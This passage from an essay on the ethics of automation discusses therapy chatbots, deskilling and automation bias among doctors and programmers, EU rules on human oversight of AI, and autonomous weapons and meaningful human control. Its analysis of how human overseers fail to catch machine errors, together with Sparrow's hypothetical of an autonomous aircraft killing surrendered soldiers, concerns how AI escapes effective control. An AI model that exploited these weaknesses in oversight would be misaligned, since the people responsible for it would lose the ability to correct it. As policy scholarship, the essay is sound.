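McCarthy also thought vague moral condemnation was dangerous because it invites abuse by whoever interprets it. Weizenbaum had called some research obscene. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy asked for a definition so that "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity.

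Weizenbaum replied to the draft in April that a cure can do too much harm. His example was prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain. It "cures" certain mental disorders, but he questioned the harm it does to the patient and to the surgeon. He accepted that a surgeon has to treat the patient as an object while operating, but he thought the surgeon should still keep the whole person in mind, and that nobody should encourage the patient to think of himself as a mere object. Weizenbaum believed that therapy by computer would necessarily encourage patients to think of themselves that way.

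McCarthy answered two days later that lobotomy was not a cure if it destroyed essential parts of the personality. He thought work on a computer therapist was premature and did not support any existing program, but he wanted researchers to judge any future one by the usual medical tests of effectiveness and side effects. Those tests would cover much of Weizenbaum's worry, because if patients come to see themselves as objects after using a program, that is a side effect researchers can look for. Weizenbaum claimed to know the result in advance when he wrote "necessarily," but he had no evidence for it.

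McCarthy was less convincing on whether a computer could understand people. He argued that its unusual experience need not prevent this, since people who are deaf and blind develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. Their example does show that a person needs little sight or hearing to develop such a view. But they have also been hungry, frightened and cared for, and Weizenbaum thought a computer would lack those experiences.

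### What computers cannot do and what they should not do

Buchanan reduced Weizenbaum's book to a short argument:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems.
3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require such understanding.

Buchanan doubted that the first premise was as simple as it looked. We want election officials to treat us as anonymous when they count our votes, and we don't feel degraded by it. A clerk who processes a passport application doesn't need to know the whole person either. Weizenbaum's principle needs to apply only where someone's character or suffering is relevant to the task.

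The second premise makes the conclusion depend on a limit to what computers can do, so the argument would fail if a computer came to understand people well. Weizenbaum also wanted to make a stronger claim, that some tasks should stay with people even if computers could do them perfectly. One test of this claim is an imaginary computer that gives every defendant the sentence the wisest judge would have given. Anyone who still objects to using it must have a reason other than its mistakes, since it makes none.

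One possible reason for leaving sentencing to people is that a convicted woman should be able to speak to someone who knows what it would mean to lose two years with her children. Another is that somebody should have to take responsibility for sending her to prison. Neither reason depends on accuracy, so both would still apply if the computer were better. Opponents of autonomous weapons make a similar appeal to dignity when they argue that only a human being should decide to kill.

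These reasons are not conclusive, however, because real judges can be tired or prejudiced. If a computer sentenced more fairly, insisting on human judges would mean that some prisoners served an extra year, and many might prefer the computer. The moral claim is still stronger for judging than for therapy, because a defendant cannot refuse a court's decision, whereas a patient can usually stop typing.

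Buchanan preferred Wiener's rule to Weizenbaum's prohibitions. He wanted managers to understand the basis of a program's advice and be willing to override it, and he wanted programs to show their reasoning so that managers could accept responsibility for the result. This would keep the gadget worshiper from using the machine to avoid responsibility. It would help a defendant less if the judge only read out a sentence that the computer had explained to the judge.

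### What a trial of a therapy chatbot can settle

McCarthy's medical tests are now possible. In March 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues published *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, which tested their program Therabot. Therabot composes its replies with a language model that the team trained further on therapy dialogues written with experts' help. They recruited 210 American adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

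The users' depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale after four weeks, compared with 2.6 points in the waiting group. After eight weeks, the scores had fallen by 7.9 points among the users and 4.2 in the waiting group. The users' anxiety symptoms and concerns about weight also improved more. They spent an average of more than six hours with the program and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

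The waiting group improved too, so Therabot's advantage on the depression scale was only about three and a half points. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, and people often feel better just because they have been given something they hope will work. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety, for example when someone mentioned suicide, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Heinz and colleagues therefore tested something close to Wiener's combination of machine and human critic, and their results are weak evidence about an unsupervised chatbot.

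They also did not compare Therabot with a therapist. Spytska (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy*, compared therapists with a chatbot called Friend among 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Anxiety scores fell by 45 to 50 per cent among women who saw therapists and by 30 to 35 per cent among those who used the chatbot. The therapists had the advantage of seeing each woman for an hour three times a week, which few health services could afford.

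Together, the trials make it hard to deny that a computer can help people in distress. They do not show that it understands them, because a treatment such as a sleeping pill can work without understanding anyone. They also do not settle whether Weizenbaum was right about how patients would come to see themselves. Researchers could study this by asking patients before and after treatment, but Heinz and colleagues measured symptoms, use of the program and patients' bond with it.

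Their finding about the bond would probably have alarmed Weizenbaum more than it reassured him. Such questionnaires ask patients whether they feel that the therapist likes and respects them. A patient who agrees may be mistaken about what she is talking to, as Weizenbaum thought ELIZA's users were, or she may know what it is and be describing how the conversations feel. Her score doesn't show which is true, but an interviewer might be able to find out.

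The moral claim also depends on what the chatbot replaces. A man facing six months on a waiting list loses no human attention by using a chatbot at night, and withholding it to protect an image of humanity would be cruel. Weizenbaum's objection is much stronger against a health service that stops hiring therapists because a program can handle several hundred patients an hour.

In August 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy by AI and barred licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, with fines of up to $10,000. State officials defended the law mainly as protection against unqualified products. Legislators who support it for that reason should relax it if careful trials continue to go well, while those who agree with Weizenbaum should keep it however good the chatbots become, and explain why to the patients who go without help.

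## Doctors and officials who supervise machines

Buchanan wanted managers to understand a program's advice and be willing to override it. To do that well, they have to recognize bad advice, a skill people usually learn by doing the work themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes this practice away. She wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, but researchers now apply her argument to doctors, pilots and programmers.

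### What automation leaves to the operator

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the plant and taking over when something goes wrong.

Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, and the output soon settles. A novice overcorrects, and the output swings around the target, a problem Wiener called hunting. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a novice again. The operator also takes over when the plant is already behaving oddly, so he needs more skill than usual, and he can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

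An operator who responds to an alarm also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Experiments beginning in the 1940s showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers may have operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

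Bainbridge called the human monitor's job "an impossible task". A computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and decide faster, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. Wiener made a similar point about time. Bainbridge added that managers often install a computer because human judgment is not good enough, and then rely on human judgment to decide whether the computer is right.

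"Impossible" is too strong for some jobs, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A railway clerk who couldn't devise a timetable can still see when one puts two trains on the same platform at the same time. The task becomes impossible when checking requires the same judgment as deciding.

Later research on pilots largely supports Bainbridge. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge had expected both manual and mental skills to fade, but the mental skills, which a supervisor needs most, seem to have been more fragile.

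Her remedies were to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or else to give them practice on simulators. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Training reduces the savings from automation, and the most reliable systems may need the most spending on it, because their operators get the least practice at work. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

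### Colonoscopy in four Polish clinics

Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for them with a camera on a flexible tube and removes them. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. A pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials found that the software raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

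Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors perform without AI software after they have worked with it. Four Polish clinics had joined a trial in late 2021 in which the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The doctors therefore still did some examinations without it, and the researchers could compare these with examinations from the three months before the software arrived. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

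Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. After it arrived, on days when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The rate fell by six percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the clinics had also changed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take other patients off their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found less. He also doubted that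 such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

The patients in the later group were also slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference to the result. The researchers couldn't adjust for how quickly the doctors worked, because they had no record of how long withdrawing the camera took, which is when doctors do most of their looking.

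The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent for the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent for the fourteen men. At the clinic with the highest starting rate, it fell by about 12 percentage points. Some of this may be regression to the mean, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge for the clinics, since a doctor or clinic with an unusually high rate in one three-month period is likely to be closer to average in the next.

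With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had any help, although that difference could be chance. This is puzzling because the assisted rate should have risen above 28.4 per cent if the doctors had lost only their unaided skill and the software worked as well as in the trials. Perhaps something affected every examination, such as the faster pace, or perhaps the doctors had become less attentive on all days and the software only partly made up for it. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Romańczyk said the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less or examined patients differently, and they did not test whether the decline was reversible.

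A larger study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single centre for three years after it put similar software in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with the software and 2,356 without, matching the patients as closely as they could. The study covered 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). In examinations without the software, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

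This study has problems too. An otherwise enthusiastic editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), points out that some of the researchers had developed the software. The matching may also have been imperfect, since doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without the software and only 16 in the group with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team attribute this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, and say that studies of deskilling vary too much for definitive conclusions.

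The Polish result is a warning, but it still needs to be tested in a randomized trial, as Budzyń and colleagues say. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill. Bainbridge's argument makes such a loss plausible but does not establish how large it is or how quickly it happens.

### Accepting bad advice

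The Polish study measured how doctors worked without the machine, not how well they noticed its mistakes. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that these abilities are different in a letter published under the study's title. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, affects a doctor while she is using the machine, whereas deskilling develops over months as she practises less. A doctor with excellent unaided skills can still accept a wrong suggestion because she is busy or trusts the machine.

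In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed how strong this bias can be. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms shown alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

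A doctor may also agree with an AI system to avoid blame. Allan Tucker, another of the experts the Science Media Centre consulted, pointed out that someone who wrongly overrules the system has to defend the decision, so it may feel safer to go along with it. Wiener suspected the same motive in his gadget worshipers, but a conscientious doctor can have it too if the hospital punishes doctors for wrongly overruling the system and not for wrongly following it.

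### Programmers learning a new library

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied people who, unlike the Polish doctors, were still learning a skill. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), which they wrote at Anthropic, they recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who knew the Python language but not Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. The programmers all completed the same exercises with Trio, but only a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. They all then took a test without the assistant.

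The programmers who had worked without AI averaged 67 per cent on the test, compared with 50 per cent for those who had used it. The AI group had finished the exercises about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a programmer needs to supervise an AI system that writes code.

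Because the assistant was assigned at random, these results are better evidence of cause than the Polish figures. But people took the test straight after the exercises, so it measured what they learned in about an hour, not what they would know after a year at work.

Scores among the programmers who used AI varied with how they used it. Those who let the assistant write everything, or kept asking it to fix errors, mostly scored below 40 per cent. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood, typically scored 65 per cent or more. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* concludes that what matters is how people use the tools. That may be right, but the programmers chose their own methods, and the curious ones might have learned more anyway. The groups were also tiny, and the smallest had only two people.

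An experiment in a Turkish high school avoids this difficulty. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help, or without AI. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without one. Students who had used the version with hints did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so the design of the tool prevented most of the harm.

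### Does it matter if the skill goes?

Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book about AI in medicine, replied to this concern with "So what?" Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* reports his argument that new technology often makes old skills obsolete without harm. Few doctors today could examine a heart as their predecessors did before the stethoscope. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they no longer need to, because the newer methods can deal with many of those complications.

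This is a good reply where the old skill was only a way of getting the result. Doctors aren't expected to check a stethoscope by putting an ear to the patient's chest, but hospitals do expect them to check AI. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, told Rosenbluth that such checking will remain necessary. An algorithm learns from data gathered at a particular time and may get worse as patients and equipment change.

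Some of this checking does not require a skilled observer. A hospital could detect that its software was deteriorating by tracking how often it marked harmless tissue. But the hospital would need results from hundreds of patients, which would come too late to help the patient being examined. If the law expects a doctor to catch an error during the examination, she still has to be able to recognize it herself.

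### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024, relies heavily on such people. It places special duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, schools, welfare offices, courts and border authorities use to make or support decisions about people. Article 14 says that developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

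- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it recommends;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another provision, Article 26, requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

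These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The later date would normally apply to software that marks polyps, since it is a medical device.

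The article's weak point is its reliance on awareness. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. A radiologist may know about the bias and still agree with a wrong automated suggestion.

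Brazil's medical council adopted a similar rule in February 2026. According to GZH's *A mão que sabia ver e desaprendeu* (2026), the rule requires human supervision, leaves the final decision to the doctor and forbids punishing doctors for rejecting an algorithm's advice. This last provision addresses the pressure Tucker described. But GZH objects that a rule can give doctors the right to disagree with a machine without giving them the competence to do so.

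### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, thinks such rules can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some protected an official's discretion to overrule the algorithm, and others required the official's involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them depend on oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot provide.

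He draws partly on research on automation bias, but he also points out that people often overrule algorithms and do it badly. In an earlier experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), he and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's score made worse predictions than the algorithm alone. They could not judge how accurate the score was, and it raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones. Alex Albright found a related problem among real judges in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). When a new policy in Kentucky recommended releasing moderate-risk defendants without requiring bail money, judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

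Green's main conclusion is that when overseers cannot correct a flawed algorithm, requiring human oversight makes the algorithm look safe without making it safer, and helps governments adopt something the public might otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The court relied partly on the judge's freedom to disagree with the score, and required written warnings about its limits. On Green's argument, neither safeguard helps much unless judges can tell which scores are wrong.

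Such rules also shift blame to the human supervisor. An agency can buy a bad system, appoint a clerk to watch it, and hold the clerk responsible for the errors she misses. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged only the safety driver.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before it adopts one, and to produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have to be able to review and reject the plan.

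### Can oversight be designed and tested?

The best reply to Green is that his evidence mostly concerns people who received a score and little help in judging it, and that good design can improve their performance. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the program made them think first, for instance by requiring their own answer before showing its advice. Adding an explanation to the advice helped less. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so a hospital that let its doctors choose might end up with a less effective design.

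Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular colonoscopy practice with the software off, just as Bainbridge proposed hand control in each shift. They also want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and they want the software to show how uncertain it is. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that they preserve skill. Yuichi Mori, one of Budzyń's co-authors, told Scientific American in 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

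Testing matters because an overseer can make a system worse. Suppose a benefits office uses software that decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. An official reviews every claim and corrects 30 of the errors, but she also reverses 4 per cent of the 950 correct decisions. This creates 38 new errors, so the office ends up with 58 instead of 50. If she wrongly reversed only 1 per cent, the total would fall to about 30. The office cannot know whether her reviews add or remove errors overall unless it gives her some claims to which it already knows the answer.

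Airports already do something like this. Software occasionally inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener spots it, and then reveals that it was a test. The tests also make the screener's work less monotonous. Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making a computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. The airport tests avoid this problem because they don't make the machine's advice less reliable.

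Green could accept nearly all of this, since he asks for evidence that oversight works and a good test would provide it. His criticism still applies to a law that requires an overseer without requiring the test. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. European regulators could demand figures on the share overseers do catch before the duties take effect, and an agency that could not produce them would have a weak case for using the system.

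Tests of this kind are much easier to arrange for doctors than for many officials. When a doctor removes a growth, a laboratory can report within days whether it was an adenoma. But a judge who jails a defendant because of a high risk score never finds out whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

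## Autonomous weapons and the demand for meaningful human control

A soldier who trusts a machine's judgment may never learn whether it was right, because an explosion can destroy the evidence of who was in a car. With an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks its own targets once somebody activates it, the soldier has no chance to disagree. A News explains that the person operating it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Such weapons can be old and simple. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area until it detects a radar transmitter and then dives into it.

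### The origin of the phrase

In April 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 published a paper on the UK government's policy towards autonomous weapons. Ministers had promised that British weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted them to explain how much control they meant. It called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

Richard Moyes, one of the group's founders, and the American researcher Heather Roff explained in a 2016 briefing why they needed the word "meaningful". Almost everyone rejects a machine that applies force with no human control. But someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him to, without understanding the situation, does not control the attack in any substantial sense.

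Reported evidence supports this second worry. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that intelligence officers in the Gaza war often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. His sources were anonymous, and the Israeli military denied using software that identifies terrorists. Even on Abraham's account, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, since people ordered the strikes, but if the account is accurate, their approval added very little.

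The group Article 36 first listed three requirements for meaningful human control. The people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason for attacking a particular object and the weapon's likely effects. One of these people must take a positive action to start the attack, and they must be accountable for the outcome. By 2016 the group also wanted the technology to be predictable and reliable, and people to be able to intervene in time.

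The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed more concrete limits since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and number of attacks, keep them away from civilians, and require supervisors who can switch them off. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) again recommended limiting their targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which would exclude a farm truck that an army is using.

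The United States prefers a looser standard. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each target, although journalists often write that it keeps a human in the loop. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American officials explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

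In 2015, the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to define meaningful human control without ruling out weapons that armies had used for decades. Bomber crews in the Second World War could not call back a bomb and often had a poor idea of where it would land. Horowitz and Scharre therefore asked for a conscious, informed decision to use the weapon, enough information to judge whether the attack was lawful, and proper testing and training. They did not require that anyone be able to intervene after launch.

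### One munition, several verdicts

Suppose a commander has a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Its camera recognizes mobile missile launchers. He limits its search to two hours and an area of 20 kilometres by 20. It has no radio link, so nobody can call it back.

The area contains four enemy launchers and 200 other vehicles. The munition recognizes a launcher 95 per cent of the time and mistakes another vehicle for a launcher only 1 per cent of the time. If it scanned every vehicle, it would on average correctly identify 3.8 launchers and mistake 2 other vehicles for launchers. If it attacks the first vehicle it identifies as a launcher, it will therefore hit the wrong vehicle about one time in three.

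Now suppose scouts have found the launchers, and the commander can shrink the area to two kilometres by two, with only two other vehicles inside. The munition would pick out, on average, 3.8 launchers and 0.02 other vehicles, so it would hit the wrong one about one time in 190. The software is the same in both cases. A shorter time limit also helps, because the commander's information goes out of date. A bus travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can reach the area from 80 kilometres away in two hours, but from less than seven in ten minutes.

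The first launch fails Article 36's standard because the commander knows what kind of thing the munition will attack but not which one or what will be near it, and he cannot intervene. He might answer that he controlled the attack because the whole two-hour search was the attack, and he ordered it. If an "attack" can include that much, control over individual attacks means little, so Article 36 has reason to resist defining the word so broadly.

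The Red Cross would accept the type of target, because a missile launcher is a military objective by nature. It would object to sending an unsupervised weapon over 400 square kilometres that probably contain villages. Horowitz and Scharre would need to know what the commander had learned about civilian traffic. If he had been told about the one-in-three error and launched anyway, his decision would be conscious and informed but probably unlawful.

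The first launch might also fail the American directive's requirements, since testers and reviewers could refuse to approve a weapon with that error rate for crowded areas. But the directive sets no maximum area, time or error rate, and a munition without a radio link can comply if it performs as its commander intends.

The second launch comes much closer to satisfying everyone. The remaining disagreement is about the radio link, which would let an operator stop the munition if the bus appeared, but only if he had time. An operator who sees the target 20 seconds before impact can check one munition fairly carefully. If he supervises 20 munitions and they all find targets together, he has one second for each. An enemy can also jam the link, which is one reason armies want weapons that work without it.

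### Who can answer for the machine?

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined a harder case in *Killer Robots* (2007), in which an autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding them would take too many resources. If a pilot had done this, we would call it a war crime and know whom to try.

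Sparrow considers who could be responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine might choose wrongly, and if it learns from experience, they could not predict what it would do. The commander sent it out but did not choose the target. The machine chose the target, but we could not punish it, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it, since we owe at least that to the people we kill. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias had already called this kind of problem a responsibility gap, meaning a harm caused by an automated system for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

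The usual reply is that unpredictability does not excuse someone who knew about it. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though he didn't choose which child. A commander who launches the munition over the large area, knowing that it will hit the wrong vehicle one time in three, is also responsible for the result. If the programmers hid the error rate from him, they are responsible instead.

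Even when everyone is careful, the munition might still hit a bus one time in 190. There may be nobody to blame for that, as when a well-aimed shell has a faulty fuse. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that responsibility is therefore the wrong test, and that we should ask whether the weapon redistributes the risks of war fairly. Governments would then have to regulate its design and manufacture, much as they set safety standards for bridges. Sparrow's responsibility gap is widest for machines that form their own plans, like his aircraft, and much narrower for a munition that looks for one kind of vehicle.

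The legal gap is harder to close. The International Criminal Court normally convicts people only for crimes they committed with intent and knowledge, so a reckless commander could escape conviction. Military law can also punish a commander who fails to prevent his subordinates' crimes, but a machine is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states pay for serious harm their autonomous weapons cause, whether or not a court can convict anyone. Such payments would help bereaved families but would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for each death.

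In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, told the UN talks that meaningful responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control. This is too strong a claim about states, which can take responsibility by paying compensation for accidents nobody controlled, but it is a sensible warning about individuals. If individuals could be held responsible without meaningful control, an army could comply with a rule on human control by naming a lieutenant as the weapon's supervisor and court-martialling her when it went wrong. Ben Green similarly feared that agencies would blame the clerks who watch their algorithms.

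### Killing without knowing what a life is

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, asked states in 2013 to pause the development of autonomous weapons. In his report to the Human Rights Council, he argued that machines lack "morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. A person who decides to kill can understand what the other person is about to lose, because he could lose it too.

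Peter Asaro, an American philosopher and co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, made a related argument in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He compared killing in war with a criminal trial. A trial is more than a method for getting the right verdict, since the accused is entitled to have people consider the case. Asaro thinks that someone may lawfully take a life only after a human being has judged whether the killing is necessary, and that we have a duty not to hand this judgment to a machine, however accurate the machine is. According to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Egypt's representative similarly said in 2023 that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people.

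An obvious difficulty is that an artillery shell cannot understand the value of a life either. Its crew may fire at a map reference and never think about the people there. The law of war also permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers because of the side they belong to, without considering them as individuals. And a human killer may understand the value of a life and enjoy ending it, in which case it is hard to see how his victim dies with more dignity than the victim of a machine.

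Heyns and Asaro could answer that a person can at least hold his fire. George Orwell described how, in the Spanish Civil War, he had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. He wrote that the man was "visibly a fellow-creature" and that he no longer felt like shooting at him. An engineer could program a machine to spare men who are holding up their trousers, but only if the engineer had thought of that case beforehand.

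Orwell could spare the man because he could see him, and artillery crews seldom see the people they fire at. The dignity argument is therefore most convincing against machines that target individual people at close range. It is weak against a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, and it applies to a munition that targets launchers only because of their crews. The Red Cross proposes much the same boundary in calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

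Even there, following the duty Asaro defends could lead to more civilian deaths. If a machine killed half as many villagers by mistake as soldiers did, many villagers would choose the machine. Anyone who would still forbid it has to explain to them why the way a soldier is killed matters more than their lives. This does not refute Asaro, but it shows that the duty would sometimes harm people other than those who follow it.

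### Unpredictable effects and the law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Attackers must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. They must also take feasible precautions and call off an attack if they discover that the target is not military.

Much of this depends on facts that no camera shows. Destroying a launcher may bring a large advantage at noon and almost none an hour later if the enemy has agreed to a ceasefire in between. A school beside it may be full in the morning and empty at night. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep. A munition that has been circling for two hours relies on what its commander knew before launch, unless it can get newer information or request it from an operator.

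The reply is that the law already deals with this. It forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires, so a state that used such a munition in a city would break existing rules. Some environments are also simple enough for a machine to handle. In the open sea, for example, few of the objects that fly straight at a warship's automatic gun at twice the speed of sound are civilian.

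This reply refutes the claim that every autonomous weapon must be unlawful. It is less helpful to an engineer or commander who needs to know whether a one-in-190 error is acceptable or whether two hours is too long. Two armies could interpret the same general rule differently, and each could sincerely say that it obeyed the law.

### Arkin's case for obedient machines

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist whose research the US Army partly funded, thinks machines might eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he notes that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of its target instead of shooting first. It feels no rage when a comrade dies. It could also record and report crimes by the soldiers around it.

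Arkin designed software he called an ethical governor, which checks every proposed attack. The robot holds its fire if any rule forbids the attack or if no order requires it to attack a target of this kind. Otherwise, the software estimates the harm to civilians and looks for the weapon and aiming point that would cause the least, and it still refuses if the harm would be excessive. In one simulation, an aircraft found a large group of enemy fighters and did not attack because they were standing in a cemetery.

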